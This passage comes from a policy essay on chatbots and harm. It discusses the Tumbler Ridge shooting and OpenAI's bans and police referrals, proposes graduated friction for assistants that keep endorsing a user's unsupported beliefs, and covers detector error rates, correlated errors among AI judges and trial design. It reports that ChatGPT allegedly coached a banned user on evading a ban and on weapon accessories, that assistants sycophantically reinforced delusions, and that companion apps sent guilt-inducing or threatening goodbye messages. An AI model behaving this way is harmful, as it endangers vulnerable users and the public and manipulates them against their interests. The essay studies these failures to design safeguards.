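Later press reports make more serious allegations. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) says ChatGPT offered tips on avoiding another ban. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes it as advising, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a report that ChatGPT also explained how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories, and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

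The public record is still incomplete. In October 2026 OpenAI was contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Changes to OpenAI's police referrals

O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. The company can also refer a user when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

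If the new criteria took effect before 10 February, OpenAI could have reported the shooter in time by applying them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, later announced that the company would re-examine older cases under the new standards. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

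CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest technology law clinic, noted that OpenAI had not yet published a plan for meeting its commitments, and argued for enforceable legal duties. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general announced a request for the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

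### What one case can establish about bans

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a ban can fail to keep a person off the service. It also shows that a company can detect a dangerous user and have staff review the account without telling anyone who might intervene. The ban may even have reduced what OpenAI knew, because the shooter's later messages came from an account the company had not connected to the first.

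It isn't clear whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. That would depend on what the messages contained, what the police already knew and what they could lawfully have done. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT moved the shooter toward violence or only responded to an existing intention. Nobody knows whether the shooter would have acted differently if OpenAI had left the account open and tried to redirect the conversations.

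The case is also known only because it ended in murder. People whom OpenAI banned for violent messages and who never hurt anyone don't appear in the news, although any referral policy would apply to them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 1,000 accounts for violent content and five of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict threshold, reviewers report four of the five and about 100 of the others (10%). Under a looser one, they report all five and about 299 of the others (30%). The looser threshold catches one more attacker and sends the police to about 199 more people who would have harmed no one.

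Many people would accept that trade to prevent a school shooting. But a police visit is far more serious than losing a chat, and some of those 199 would be teenagers writing horror stories or people in a mental health crisis. Users who expect their messages to reach the police may also stop confiding in the assistant or move to a service that doesn't report anyone. These risks are reasons to have trained people make each referral, but they don't justify waiting until someone has told a chatbot the target, the weapon and the date.

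### What a defensible ending needs

Ending the conversation is appropriate when the assistant has gone back to endorsing a claim after at least one attempt to correct it. The rules below apply this criterion to the man and his secret group.

1. He gets notice. Before the chat closes, a message tells him: "This assistant has repeatedly supported the idea that a group is behind your promotion, without evidence. If you continue on this subject, the chat will close. You can still ask about anything else."
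2. He gets a reason that blames the assistant and makes no guess about his mental health, so a false alarm accuses nobody.
3. He gets a route to a person. The closing screen offers a draft message to the friend who knows the colleague, details of an employment adviser, and the one-page note described earlier. He can still read and download the old chat. Crisis help remains available, and if he seems to be in distress or dependent on the assistant, a trained person joins before the chat closes.
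4. He can appeal to a human reviewer, who answers within two working days and can reopen the chat.
5. The next chat has a rule. He can start one immediately on any other subject. The closed subject reopens after 24 hours, with the partial reset described earlier. The same rule applies if he edits an old message, which closes the gap in Claude's version.

The right to appeal limits how often a company should end chats, because it needs enough staff to review the appeals. The general detector in the earlier calculation would raise about 8.5 million alarms a week among 800 million users. If every alarm ended a chat and 1% of users appealed, reviewers would face 85,000 appeals a week. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 350 people, or 3,500 if 10% appealed.

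To enforce the fifth rule, the company has to keep a record that it closed the subject. It should store only the subject and the date, show the man that record, and delete it after 30 days, so that a temporary ending doesn't leave a lasting file on his beliefs.

But if he names someone and describes a plan to hurt them, the assistant should refuse to help with the plan and keep the conversation open while a trained reviewer reads it and decides whether to call the police. Any ban should come after that decision, and the reviewer should record the reasons for it. If the company later loosens its criteria for calling the police, it should reassess recent bans under the new criteria within days, starting with the users its reviewers found hardest to judge.

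## Choosing how strong the friction should be

When an alarm goes off, a company has to decide which of these measures to use. In the earlier calculation, about 6% of the general detector's alarms were correct, so each correct intervention would come with about 16 mistaken ones.

A simple rule weighs the chance that an alarm is right against the harm of a mistake. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are right, *B* the good that a correct intervention does and *C* the harm that a mistaken one does. Intervening does more good than harm when:

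*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If only 6% of interventions are correct, a correct one has to do about 16 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm for the benefits to match the harms. Changing the reply might meet that threshold, but ending the conversation probably wouldn't.

### Four levels

In the graduated response below, each level adds to the ones before it. The thresholds are starting points for testing.

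| Level | Signal required | Action | Cost of a false alarm | Condition for stepping down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed reply | The assistant has endorsed the same unsupported claim in three of its last five replies | A separate model, which can't see those endorsements, writes the next reply and corrects the claim | One answer that may miss the point | Automatic after one reply |
| 2. Notice and pause | Six endorsements in the last ten replies, and over an hour of chatting | The ten-second pause, with a notice about the endorsements and an easy way to stop | Ten seconds and some irritation | Ten replies in a row without an endorsement |
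| 3. Break from the subject | Endorsements resume after level 2, and a different kind of evidence, such as lost sleep, also suggests escalation | 24 hours without this subject, and a one-page note to show a friend | A day's work on one subject | The user returns less sure, or a week passes without an alarm |
| 4. Ending | The assistant endorses the claim again after level 3 and a fresh correction | A warning, then a closed chat, with a route to a person and an appeal | Losing a chat the user may value | The subject reopens after 24 hours, and the record expires after 30 days |

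Some messages should bypass the levels. A specific plan to hurt someone goes to a trained reviewer, a request for help with a hostile message triggers the 20-minute break, and a user in crisis gets help immediately. The table omits caps because they apply regardless of topic, so they work better as limits that people set for themselves.

Reducing friction matters as much as increasing it, because some conversations recover, as one group of simulations did in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. If the friction never eased, users in such conversations would still face it after the problem had passed.

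Separate software should count the endorsements, because the assistant may not recognise that the conversation is escalating. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), some models moved from discussing simulated delusions to recommending help as the delusions escalated. Four others discussed the delusions less and offered more emotional support, but never recommended help or treated the delusions as a clinical problem.

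Some evidence suggests that changing a reply inconveniences users little. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, tested a filter on 1,250 single exchanges, many of them about subjects such as hate and violence. When the filter blocked every reply it flagged, 9.6% of exchanges ended in a block. When a small model rewrote those replies instead, only 0.24% did. The same 30 harmful replies got through either way, because the filter had missed them. But some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm left out information about crisis services, which a changed reply should always keep. Rewriting was also easier in these single exchanges than it would be in a delusional spiral, where there would be earlier endorsements to take back.

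### From 6% to 53%

Level 3 needs a second check because a day-long break is too disruptive to impose on 16 people who don't need it for each one who does. Suppose this check catches 90% of the people who are escalating and passes 95% of those who aren't. It would flag about 57 of the 63 people the first detector flagged correctly, and about 50 of the 999 flagged wrongly. That leaves 107 alarms, of which 57, or 53%, are correct.

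Calculating with odds gives the same result. The odds that an alarm is correct are about 1 to 16 after the first check. The second check has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%), which raises the odds to 18 to 16. A break is now justified if a correct one does at least about 0.9 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. A third check of the same quality would leave 51 correct alarms and two or three mistaken ones, which might be accurate enough to justify ending the conversation.

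Human reviewers could supply that third check, but only for some cases. Across 800 million weekly users, the first two checks would together flag about 850,000 people a week. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 3,500 full-time staff, so the company would have to reserve reviewers for proposed endings, appeals and threats.

### When the second check repeats the first one's mistakes

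The 53% assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two language models may not, because they learned from much of the same text and would be reading the same conversation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models.

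In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The models averaged about 92% accuracy, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If the second check for escalation shared the first check's mistakes to the same degree, it would flag about 385 of the 999 people the first check wrongly flagged, instead of 50. Only 13% of the remaining alarms would be right. Judging answers is a different task from detecting escalation, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but 13% is too low to justify a day-long break.

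Adding more models may not solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges, and even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Review by a different model can still help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small study of code and documents with planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together caught 57%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence.

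Companies may also add a second model mainly to save money. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a small Claude model screened out 78.4% of conversations before a larger one examined the rest for signs that AI use was disempowering people. The small model missed about 12% of the conversations the larger one would have marked as relevant. The researchers did not measure whether the screening reduced false alarms.

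Combining different kinds of evidence is safer. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had posted toxic comments were invited to talk to a chatbot. To qualify, a person needed both a comment that moderators had removed and a high toxicity score from software. The required score was higher when the removal had been automatic, which makes sense because two automated judgements are more likely to be wrong in the same way.

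For an assistant, the second check could look only at hours of use, not the text. A novelist writing a paranoid narrator may produce text that resembles real paranoia, but usually won't stay up until 4 a.m. three nights in a row.

### Forty turns

Suppose the man who lost his promotion talks to an assistant over several nights. As in the earlier example, he starts 2% sure that a secret group caused this, and his odds are multiplied by 1.5 each time the assistant agrees.

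The first six replies are sensible. In turns 7 to 9 the assistant agrees that the promotions look coordinated, which triggers level 1. In turn 10 it withdraws that claim and says what evidence is missing. The user complains that the assistant has lost its nerve, and in turns 12 to 14 it agrees with him again. That makes six endorsements in ten replies, and he has been typing for over an hour, so his next message triggers the notice and the ten-second pause. He sends the message anyway and gets another correction.

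The assistant doesn't endorse the user's views on the second night, but on the third it agrees with him in turns 22 to 24. It is four in the morning, and he has been up past three each night, although he used to log off by eleven. The subject is then closed for 24 hours, but the assistant still helps him with his CV when he asks in turn 25.

If each correction halved his odds, which is roughly what a single tailored message did in *Just the Facts*, he would be 16% sure of the plot by then. If he ignored both corrections, as a man still typing at four on the third night probably has, he would be 44% sure. If the assistant had agreed in every reply from turn 7, he would be 97% sure. Nearly all the benefit comes from the replies in which the assistant did not agree, and the ten-second pause adds nothing in this calculation.

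During the break he might speak to the friend who knows the colleague. The friend's objection would take him from 44% to about 7%, and he would return to level 1. Suppose instead that he talks to nobody. He starts a new chat at turn 26, and the assistant keeps the focus on the missing evidence until he pastes in the old transcript at turn 33. It agrees with him in turns 34 to 36, corrects itself in turn 37 and agrees again in turn 38. A warning appears, but he continues on the same subject. The chat closes after turn 40, leaving him with a draft message to his friend.

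A novelist whose narrator believes in the same group could trigger the same early alarms. At turn 10, a reply points out that the narrator's evidence is weak, which may or may not be useful to her. Later she has to wait ten seconds, explains that she is writing fiction, and continues. She works in the mornings, so her hours don't trigger the check and she never reaches level 3. If she worked through three nights to meet a deadline, she could be one of the 50 people who lose access for a day by mistake, and she would need a quick appeal.

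The man could also say that he is writing a novel. The system should believe him while he asks for scenes and dialogue. If he asks which real people at his firm belong to the group, he is again implying that the group exists.

### Overriding an adult's choice

Adults are entitled to hold strange beliefs and to stay up late discussing them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of the user's longer-term good, and whether companies have any right to decide what that good is. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that chatbots should act like fiduciaries, advisers who must put the client's interests first. It answers the worry that such a chatbot would refuse to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy by saying that an adviser can give guidance and still leave the decision to the client.

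That reply works well for level 1, because nobody has a right to an assistant's false agreement and the man is free to reject a correction. But at levels 3 and 4 the company restricts him. The best justification is that its own product helped build his belief and has failed to stop reinforcing it. That justification doesn't apply if the assistant has disagreed throughout and he simply wants to keep arguing, so the company should then offer him a break but not impose one.

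*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, notes that heavy-handed guidance can provoke people to resist it. Restrictions may therefore fail to achieve their purpose, which is another reason to start with the mildest measure.

### Unpopular politics

A system for catching extremism could easily end up penalising lawful opinions that its designers dislike. The assistant has no reason to correct a user who wants much less immigration, because that is a preference. But the idea that a hidden group organises immigration to replace white people is a factual claim without evidence. The friction levels should apply only when the assistant endorses claims of that kind. Because real conspiracies exist, the assistant should correct such a claim by saying what evidence is missing, without calling the user an extremist.

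Detectors that look for offensive language will be less fair than detectors that count the assistant's endorsements. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the tweets that a classifier scored as most hateful. On average across languages, 38% of these tweets were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group, and this was the largest group of mistakes. Most of the other mistakes quoted or mentioned hatred without expressing it, or depended on context or spelling. A detector that looks for offensive language would flag an extremism researcher who pastes in a manifesto. One that counts endorsements should not, provided the assistant explains the manifesto without agreeing with it.

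Small differences in accuracy can produce very unequal treatment. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of users with a particular political view but 1% of everyone else, people with that view are three times as likely to face a mistaken intervention. A company should test the detector on matched conversations from opposing political sides and publish the false-alarm rate for each side.

### Monitoring private talk

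The lower levels need little surveillance. Software has to process the assistant's last ten replies to count endorsements, but it can discard the count when the chat closes. Level 3 is more intrusive because it compares hours of use over several nights. The device could store that record and send only a yes or no.

*Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from how they use their computers. It acknowledges that companies or governments could use such insights for surveillance or persuasion, and that people may dislike how much an AI perceives about them. It recommends explicit consent and control over what the system collects. If the man refuses to let his device record his hours, the company should offer the break as a suggestion, even though some of the people who most need it will decline.

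### Where users go instead

People who dislike friction can switch to one of many other chatbots, perhaps Gab's, which encouraged extremism throughout the audit by Dukić and colleagues. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, launched a benchmark in July. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), the benchmark tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts. About a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, and openly available models without their safety controls complied with almost every request. Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026) reports that by October the organisation had tested more than 130 models, and three in five had failed. The benchmark measures whether models help with attacks, not whether they agree with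 extremist beliefs, but it shows how uneven safeguards are.

Switching assistants is also getting easier. Google and Meta let users import chat files from other services, and Claude can import a summary of another assistant's memory. These features give people useful freedom, but they could carry a delusion and the old assistant's endorsements of it into a new service. Exports should therefore put any corrections next to the replies they correct.

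Strong friction can do more harm than good if it drives people to a worse service. If moving to that service does three times as much harm as a break does good, the break helps overall only when fewer than a quarter of the people who receive it leave. Few people would switch services over a single less agreeable reply, but ending the conversation gives them an obvious reason to.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that persistent flattery led many ChatGPT users to look for more neutral or direct assistants. A company that corrects its assistant's flattery might keep these users.

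### The business of delaying goodbyes

Friction that shortens conversations can cost a company money. Many companion apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or adverts, and some add obstacles to leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues had software chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. Five of the apps answered 37.4% of the goodbyes with a manipulative message, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some messages tried to make the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and sold no premium extras at the time, produced no manipulative messages.

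The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 people. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. The curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect did not depend on a long relationship.

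Customers may not stop using an app because of its most effective tactic. In another experiment, people rated how likely they would be to stop using an app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, and 43 after the curiosity message. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. Karpas reports that most state bills on chatbots require disclosure but don't address manipulative design.

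Later studies found similar pressure outside the laboratory. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five companion apps and found that all five had designs that pushed users toward more engagement or spending. HiWaifu, for example, prompted users to talk to similar characters whenever they closed a chat. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One had decided to delete the app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. Another tried to break up with a possessive character, which replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She said this frightened her, although she knew the character wasn't a real person.

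The incentive is less clear for general-purpose assistants. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra reply, so its heaviest users may be unprofitable. But it still wants them to renew. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations tended to be longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient, so a team that judged level 1 by user retention might conclude that correcting such claims was a mistake. The people who set the thresholds should therefore not be responsible for increasing use.

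Before adding any friction, a company should remove the obstacles to leaving. The assistant can answer a goodbye with a goodbye and ask no further question. This requires only simple detection of farewells, which are common in long conversations, where they matter most. More than half of the longest conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined included one.

### Friction chosen in advance

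Some users already ask for friction. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes users who gave ChatGPT standing instructions to push back or asked it to find the blind spots in their views. Someone who has asked for disagreement is less likely to see it as censorship.

Like Claude's optional reminders, however, friction that users choose misses most people who don't expect to need it. Friction that the company imposes can reach the man, but it also causes the false alarms and gives the company power over what he can discuss.

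Warnings alone may be too weak, even for people who choose them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) studies software that works for the user and warns of manipulation by a chatbot, but cites evidence that people who recognise manipulation can still fall for it. A setting that acts, such as a lock at midnight, should be more reliable than a warning.

A company could combine the two approaches by asking every new user what should happen if the assistant keeps supporting an unproven idea late at night. The options could be a notice, a break until morning or a message to a named friend. Levels 2 and 3 would apply by default to people who skip the question, and a novelist could switch them off. Level 1 would apply to everyone, because it corrects the company's own product. The company would reserve Level 4 for cases where those corrections keep failing.

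Users should be able to tighten these settings immediately, but a request to loosen them should take effect the next day, so that the man can't cancel his midnight lock at 11:55 p.m.

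## Testing whether the friction works

A midnight lock will shorten the man's sessions whether or not it helps him. A company should therefore decide what counts as success before it looks at its data, because the outcomes that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to improve without helping anyone. This table orders outcomes from the easiest to measure to the most meaningful.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
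|---|---|---|
| Shorter sessions | Usage logs | The user opens more sessions or goes to another service |
| Milder replies | Judges score the assistant's messages | The user's belief stays the same |
| Weaker conviction | Ask how sure the user is, from 0 to 100, some days later | The user gives whatever answer reopens the subject |
| Renewed contact with other people | Ask whom the user has talked to, and about what | Those people may share the belief |
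| Less harm | Ask about sleep, work, relationships, hospital stays and violence | Serious harm is rare, so a change may be luck |

Suppose the man chats from one until four every night. The company adds a notice after 45 minutes, and each time it appears, he closes the chat and opens another. His average session falls from 180 minutes to 45, but he now has four a night and still goes to bed at four, just as sure of the plot. Session length may be a poor sign of trouble in general. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to chatbots and how their use changes over time may be better signs of dependence.

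People can also benefit without a clear change in use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which some participants gave up AI for a while. Two weeks after that period ended, they were still less lonely than the comparison group. Use fell among the 172 who shared their usage records, but the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance. A company that looked only at its logs could have missed the benefit.

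Surveys can also mislead. If we ask the man only whether he would like to see more of his friends, we won't learn whether he has called one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some people talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, while others played word games. After one week and again after two, the chatbot users felt a stronger desire to connect with others, but the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the effect on their relationships.

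### How tests with simulated users work

Researchers usually start with simulated users, which let them run thousands of conversations without hurting anyone. They write a script that describes a character and a belief, and a language model plays that character in a conversation with the chatbot. People or another model then score the chatbot's replies against a list of behaviours. The researchers compare the scores of different chatbots, or of one chatbot with and without a safeguard.

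Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used this method on two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4o and its successor ChatGPT-5. They tested each on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which programmers use to send text to a model. Most automated tests use the API, but ordinary users don't. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting "seeker" who enjoys theories and lets the chatbot lead them into delusional thinking. The 14 opening messages covered subjects such as secret vaccine contracts, weather control and personal messages hidden in everyday noise. Each of the 56 conversations lasted 20 turns. For the website conversations, research assistants pasted messages between the two models by hand.

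On the website, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, counting flattery, escalation, support for delusions and bad advice. But ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, and suggested outside help about 40 times less often. If a company tests friction only through the API, its results may not apply to people who use the website.

On the website, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but that average hides a difference in timing. ChatGPT-4o suggested it mostly in the first few turns, while ChatGPT-5 did so more and more as the conversation went on, when a user in a spiral needs it most.

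In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) added a control that earlier tests lacked, a version of each character with the same distress but no delusion. They drew on 40 reported cases to create 30 characters and ran each one in both versions. The two versions started with identical messages, became more distressed over 16 turns, and brought up self-harm, suicide or hurting someone in the last four. The full study covered 4,200 conversations with six models.

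GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. The matched conversations help to explain why the weaker models failed. In the last four turns, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, directed characters to help in 37.2% of its replies when they were merely distressed, but in only 8.3% when they were deluded. Yet when asked to rate the character's distress, the models rated it about as high in both versions, so they could detect the distress but still didn't act on it.

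Aquilina and colleagues then tried several ways of prompting four of these models, which is close to a test of the changed reply, the mildest level of friction. Only one significantly reduced support for delusions. It had the model judge whether the user held delusional beliefs and then write itself advice on how to respond. This method depended on the model recognising delusions, which was unreliable, as OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages. Summarising the conversation before replying made the models less likely to direct the character towards help, which is a concern for assistants that carry summaries from one chat to the next. None of the characters believed that someone was plotting against them, so the results may not apply to the case of the man and the secret group.

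The Elevate benchmark is closer to his case. The Christchurch Call Foundation and its partner Digital Public Square built it to test how chatbots handle conversations that could lead toward violent extremism. According to Windeler and Rice, the panel that checks the scenarios for realism includes practitioners who work with people leaving violent movements. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, about the test, which covered 11 chatbots.

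Elevate has two kinds of scenario. In "exploration", the simulated user mainly wants information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or to give only part of an answer. In "expression", the user airs a grievance, as the man does, and the chatbot has to avoid pushing him further toward an ideology. A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges decide that it failed. Rice explains that the benchmark doesn't require unanimity because people disagree about where harm begins at such an early stage.

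That rule is sensible, but it discards information. With five judges, a conversation that two would fail gets the same pass as one that none would fail. Publishing how the judges split would show which conversations are disputed. Elevate also compares chatbots rather than safeguards, so a company testing friction would have to run the same scenarios with and without friction.

### Whether the judges agree

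In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants and GPT-5 each graded every reply. The researchers measured agreement with a correlation, which is 1 if two judges' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The research assistants' scores had a correlation of 0.41 with each other and about 0.50 with GPT-5's.

People agreed more with GPT-5 than with each other, probably because GPT-5 applied the criteria more consistently. A consistent grader will often match two erratic ones better than they match each other. But consistent grades can still be wrong, and some of the models GPT-5 graded were from its own family. The main results held when the researchers used only the human grades.

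Agreement also depended on the behaviour. The two assistants' scores correlated at 0.68 for suggestions to seek help, but only 0.22 for pushback and 0.11 for redirection. It is easier to spot a helpline number than to judge whether a reply really challenged a belief. A company that improves only what its judges can agree on may end up with an assistant that often suggests seeking help but is no better at pushback or redirection.

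Aquilina and colleagues got better agreement with narrower criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between human and AI judges was 0.72 to 0.82 on safety questions, such as whether a reply confirmed a delusion. On empathy it was only 0.31 to 0.55, and the human judges agreed with each other no better.

Rare behaviours are even harder to label reliably. In a check of 20 messages from the Stanford logs, Gemini labelled ten as cases of a chatbot discouraging violence, but Moore and colleagues' human reviewers agreed with only three of those labels. The sample is tiny, but the disagreement makes the study's figures on how chatbots responded to violent thoughts uncertain.

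For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges from simulated conversations. The researchers adjusted the ratings for how strict each doctor was before comparing them with an AI judge's. The comparison therefore tests whether the doctors and the AI rank replies in the same order from harmless to harmful, but not whether they use the same threshold for harm. A company needs such a threshold to decide when friction starts.

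### Why a simulated user can't calm down

Simulated users can look convincing. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), ten of the project's own experts read 86 simulated conversations and rated 81% of them somewhat or very realistic. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judging conversations one at a time can miss patterns across the whole set. For instance, each simulated user might seem believable alone even though all of them give in after the fourth objection.

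Comparisons with real people have found such patterns, though in ordinary tasks such as shopping. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too similarly and lacked realistic frustration, so AI assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the customer could shift an assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points. If friction appeared to cut escalation by five points in a simulation, the choice of simulator could account for the entire drop.

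The missing frustration is a particular problem here because friction annoys people, and whether they calm down or become more stubborn depends on how they react to it.

Better simulators would not fully solve this. *AI Psychosis* instructed a language model to write one to three sentences in a real person's style. A model can do that well, but it has no anger that could fade, and it can't go to bed or phone a friend. In Kirgis and colleagues' audit, one simulated user finally took ChatGPT-5's advice and said it was calling a crisis line. It kept chatting while it reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, yet a judge counting accepted referrals would have recorded a success.

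The script can also prevent the outcome that friction is meant to produce. Kirgis and colleagues told Kimi K2 never to end the conversation, and to restart it if it stalled. A simulated user with these instructions can't take a break, close the chat or leave for another service, and a ten-second pause has no effect on a program that doesn't experience waiting. Human testers, such as the analysts in the extremism audit by Dukić and colleagues, can get impatient, but they are also playing a role.

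So simulation can test the changed reply and the detector, but not whether a pause, a break or an ending helps anyone. Real transcripts test the changed reply better than invented characters do. Mehta and colleagues recommend replaying real delusional conversations and checking whether a chatbot can recover after writing something harmful. *DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, uses excerpts from real conversations for this reason, and notes that none of the earlier tests it reviewed used them.

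A replay also makes the comparison fairer. In a live simulation, the user reacts to each reply, so two conversations that differ at turn 5 have little in common by turn 15. In a replay, a company could freeze the man's transcript after the assistant's third endorsement, generate 100 replies with the safeguard and 100 without it, and count how often the assistant withdraws the claim in each set.

### A trial inside a product

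To find out whether a break or an ending helps people, a company needs the kind of random comparison suggested earlier for the ten-second pause. Comparing flagged users before and after a break would make the break look more effective than it is, because users tend to be flagged when things are at their worst, and some would be calmer a week later anyway.

The company should assign each user, with all their chats and devices, to one group for the whole trial. The 19 people in the Stanford logs had about 250 conversations each. If a company had randomly assigned each conversation instead, these people would have encountered the friction in about half of theirs, and would soon have learned to open new chats until it went away. In the comparison group, the software should record when it would have added friction but not add it, so that researchers can compare people in both groups at the same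 point.

Follow-up has to continue after the chat ends, even for users who leave the service. The company could ask people a day, a week and a month later how sure they are, whom they have talked to, how they are sleeping and which other chatbots they use. Some might also agree to share usage records from those services. The analysis must keep everyone in the group they were first assigned to. Otherwise, if 100 people in each group are escalating and friction drives 30 people in its group to a rival where they carry on, the company will see 30% fewer people escalating in its logs even though nobody is better off.

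Consent is difficult because someone deep in a delusional spiral may not be able to weigh a request to take part. It's better to ask users when they open an account, explain that some people will get pauses or breaks and others won't, and let anyone withdraw. Both groups should keep the company's existing crisis help and other safeguards. An independent board should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial, for example if more people in one group need emergency care.

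*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* describes its rating exercise as part of Microsoft's standard product development, not as research on human subjects. That description is reasonable when doctors read invented chats. Companies may be tempted to apply it to all friction testing, but it would be much harder to defend for experiments on people who may be ill.

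### How many users it takes

Suppose the outcome is the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which OpenAI estimated at 0.07%. The company wants to be able to detect a fall of a fifth, to 0.056%. Trials often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is:

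*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the rate without friction (0.0007) and *d* is the fall (0.00014), which gives about 570,000 users per group. A more exact formula gives about 504,000. With 570,000 users per group, roughly 400 people would show the signs without friction and 320 with it, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 80. With 10,000 per group, the expected numbers would be seven without friction and between five and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

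The trial would require more than a million users, which only a large provider has, and that figure assumes the provider counts the cases perfectly. The detector in the earlier calculations would flag 1.06% of users without friction and 1.05% with it, because nearly all the flags in both groups would be false alarms. Detecting the same improvement with it would take about 11 million users per group.

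Attacks are too rare for any company to show in a trial that its friction prevents them. If one user in a million committed an attack each year, detecting a 20% drop would require following 400 million people per group for a year. The two groups together would equal all of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Any company that claims to have shown this effect in a trial should have to explain how.

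A trial that measures conviction among flagged users is much more practical. When comparing averages, a rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 × (*s* / *d*)² users, where *s* is how widely people's scores typically vary and *d* is the difference to detect. Suppose scores vary by 25 points and a break lowers conviction by five points among people who are really escalating. If every flagged user were really escalating, 400 users per group would be enough.

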